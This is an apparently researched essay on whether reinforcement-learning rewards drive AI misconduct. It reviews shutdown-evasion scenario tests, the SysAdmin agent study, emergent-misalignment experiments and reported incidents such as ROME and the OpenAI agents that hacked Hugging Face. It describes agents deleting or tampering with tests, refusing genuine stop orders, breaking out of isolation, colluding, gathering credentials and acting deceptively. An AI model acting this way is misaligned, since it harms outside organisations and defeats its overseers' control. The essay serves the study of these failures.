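The judging is the study's weakest part. GPT-4o produced the scores above, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on an average of 69% of answers, ranging from 55% at step 200 to 88% for the final version. Alparslan and colleagues take this as moderate support for the decline, but their figures suggest that Gemini rated almost no answers as instrumental in any version. At most checkpoints, the agreement rate exactly equals the share of answers that GPT-4o rated harmless, as it would if Gemini had rated them all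 harmless. The average gap between the judges' scores also nearly equals GPT-4o's average score. If Gemini scored nearly every answer close to 0, its scores can't confirm either the rise or the decline.

The team also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they reach an answer, and reinforcement learning can make them write much more, as it did with R1-Zero. If later versions more often reached the limit before they finished reasoning, the judge would have had less of a plan to read, and the rate could have fallen for that reason alone.

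The decline in Olmo 3 is consistent with Højmark and colleagues' finding that later versions of o3 sided with the grader more. A model could side with its grader more and still write less about evading shutdown. Olmo 3 may also have developed neither habit, since the attempt to reproduce the o3 result in it failed.

### Agents in charge of a computer

A model's answer to a written scenario may be a poor guide to how it would act. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested behaviour by putting seven models in charge of a Linux computer in a sealed-off environment. Each run was a single session of ten maintenance, configuration or security tasks, with up to 25 turns per task. The team defined power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination more than the task required.

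The instructions in each run included one of two warnings, both, or neither. One warning was that the model would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. The other was that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

A language-model judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks, and found no missed cases in a sample of the rest. Corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, since it finished one task and started the next without waiting for instructions. The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. The uncorrected rate was 2% with neither warning and 1% with the threat alone.

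Several models cheated more often than they sought power. The judge's scores for gaming the tests averaged about 9% for GPT-5 mini and 8% for GPT-5.2, which in one run deleted a test script after failing to pass it for 15 turns. Grok 4 Fast cheated least because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It never looked at the test files, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks, compared with up to 75% for GPT-5.2. The team concluded that cheating required pressure to succeed, persistence and the ability to work out how the tests worked. An agent that lacks this ability or gives up easily is safer mainly because it is less useful.

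Some models also refused orders to stop. Partway through a run, the experimenters sent a security alert with the correct verification code, telling the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. *SysAdmin* scores these refusals separately, so its power-seeking rates exclude the behaviour that most resembles resisting shutdown.

The models cited possible fraud, not survival, as their reason for continuing. Claude argued that the alert had arrived as a message from a user and that an attacker could have copied the code. But these alerts were genuine, and an operator with a real emergency would have failed to stop the work, although a model that obeyed every impostor would also be unsafe. Opus 4.6 also showed some concern for its own survival. When its pass rate was just under 70%, it went back to repair earlier tasks and said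 it wanted to get above the threshold.

These results are mildly reassuring about the models of late 2025 and early 2026, at least over short tasks. Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts, at 8.7% for those that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% for those that took five or fewer. The difference might be due to harder tasks, more opportunities to seek power or more confusion. The study compares finished models, so we can't use it to determine whether reinforcement learning made any of them more likely to seek power.

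### Bad advice and bad characters

A model can also become harmful without reasoning that power is useful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

The insecure code alone doesn't explain the broad misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of it disappeared when experimenters presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to have learned less from the code than from what the exchange implied about an assistant that gives dangerous code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

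Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They found that training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it, but training on correct answers didn't. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

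*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Wang and colleagues counted answers that showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. They didn't count answers that only expressed a wish for more power, so these rates don't measure power-seeking.

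The models in the experiments above had thousands of bad answers to copy, but the OpenAI team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a number. The team gave o3-mini requests in four areas and had a grader reward inaccurate answers. The model became more misaligned as training went on. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, which is consistent with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning strengthens a model's existing tendencies.

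Counting the bits in a reward would not lead us to expect such a broad change. The team's explanation is that general misalignment is easy to specify because pretraining has already given the model a representation of it. Stories, arguments and online discussions include many people who deliberately give bad advice. Because the model has already learned such characters, the reward only has to make one more likely to appear and doesn't have to describe it.

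The team looked for this character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared which features were active before and after training on bad advice. The feature they named the "toxic persona" had the strongest influence on misaligned behaviour. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some o3-mini models.

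*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a similar explanation during training. Blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's internal activity reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding those directions to a model that had received no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Blocking the same directions in the parameter updates reduced misalignment only to 26.6%.

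These interventions are good evidence that such features help cause the behaviour, but they don't explain why narrow training activates them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the explanation as contested. It also cites evidence that measured rates change substantially with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The misbehaviour also varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards, which fits the view that the training activates something already there.

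The same view would explain why the misalignment is sometimes easy to reverse. In the OpenAI experiments, training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Steering the Llama model towards honesty worked less well, lowering its rate of misalignment from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

Emergent misalignment counts against the prediction that a narrow objective produces a narrow agent. A pretrained model can learn something broad from narrow training because the breadth is already in the model, much as practice on one maths problem improved a model's results in other subjects. In the persona-subspace study, broad misalignment increased when the same amount of bad data was spread over more subjects. The toy model of reward-seeking would predict this if every subject strengthens the same character.

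### A grader that misses cheating

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. Wang and colleagues studied two copies of a model in the o3-mini family that were trained on the same kinds of programming problems. One copy had a grader that didn't detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

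Neither copy gave any misaligned answers on the main set of questions, but the cheating copy behaved worse on two more specific tests. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. On this test, it became more deceptive as training went on, while the other copy became less deceptive. The cheating copy was also more willing to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective.

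The team also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. This model too gave no misaligned answers on the main questions, but it became more likely to deceive, sabotage oversight and invent facts. The toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model, though less active than in models trained on bad advice. This higher activity might be an early warning of broader misconduct, or it might only show that the model associates cheating with unpleasant people.

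The o3-mini comparison comes closer than any of the benchmarks to testing how a reward affects behaviour. The two copies started from the same point, trained on the same kinds of task, and learned from a score for their programs. They behaved differently because of what the weak grader failed to check. This supports the argument about omitted values more than any general claim about simple rewards, since the copy with the stricter grader learned from programming tests without acquiring these habits.

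A model's starting point also matters. A version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Training it on examples of cheating, or even on harmless answers written by people, could raise that rate up to threefold. The misaligned answers were mostly of the same few kinds as before, which suggests that the training amplified existing problems rather than creating a new character.

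### Agents that exceeded their tasks

An Alibaba-affiliated research team has described an agent, ROME, that tried to acquire resources during training. It attempted to mine cryptocurrency without permission and triggered internal security alarms, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, describes programming tasks checked by automatic tests, much like the tasks in RLVR. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that the researchers called ROME's behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning.

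ROME's behaviour looks like the resource acquisition that Omohundro predicted, but we can't tell from the press accounts why it happened. They don't mention a comparable run with a different reward, and it is unclear how mining cryptocurrency would have helped the agent pass its tests. Training could have reinforced a useful plan or a habit of trying things that happened to include mining.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of case in July 2026. In six of the 141,006 cybersecurity test runs it reviewed, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target, and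 they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. One model tried several ways to get money, unsuccessfully, because it needed to pay for something in its plan. This is a small example of seeking resources as a means to an end, in this case the assigned task. The models also behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real. The oldest continued its attack in all four runs, another persuaded itself that its target was not real, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading too much into this comparison because the three models faced different situations.

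In the OpenAI case, also from July 2026, agents circumvented controls more deliberately. During internal cybersecurity tests, they got around the controls meant to isolate them, set up an unauthorized way to exchange messages, and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat on the tasks as a main cause.

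The agents had little hope of solving many of the tasks honestly. No OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In the game-playing experiments, an agent that couldn't find a sparse reward wandered around or stood still. The agents working on the 898 tasks were capable enough to look for answers outside the test, so a pass rate of zero made them more dangerous.

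Most of them had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked whether the solver had used the intended method, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own grader didn't check the method, so continuing the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is the closest of these cases to what the power-seeking argument predicts, because access and credentials could serve many purposes. Other agents with the same kind of assignment described the activity as unethical and refused to take part.

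OpenAI says training may have contributed to the incident. In a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more frequent, and training then reinforced them. A LessWrong post argues that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just following instructions too eagerly. It favours reward-seeking as an explanation but accepts that the experiment on o3 doesn't prove it.

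Independent evidence on this point is limited. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The relevant training began earlier, in May. METR has since called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

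### Rare events and missing comparisons

None of these investigations showed that the simplicity of a reward caused an incident. The OpenAI agents had a pass-or-fail target, but they also had impossible tasks, very large reasoning budgets, flawed isolation and a way to influence one another, and they lacked some normal safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The model's training reward was the same in both conditions, so the reward can't have been the only factor.

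Incidents show what agents can do with real access, including things a benchmark would probably miss. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500. If agents misbehaved that rarely in *SysAdmin*, there would be an 89% chance of seeing no misbehavior in its 2,800 tasks. Even Grok 4 Fast's absence of power-seeking in 400 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 130.

Scenario tests are more useful for tracking a tendency over time, because researchers can give the same 76 questions to every version of a model. But these tests can't show that a model would carry out the plan it describes. Training experiments are better at identifying causes, because researchers decide how two copies of a model will differ. But researchers usually choose a reward they expect to cause misconduct, so the results don't show how often ordinary training causes it.

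OpenAI's response to the incident could provide part of the missing comparison. The company is making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with these graders and one with only a pass or fail grade, then give both impossible problems. If only the second copy searched for answers in places it had no permission to access, that would be much stronger evidence against the simple reward than any incident has provided.
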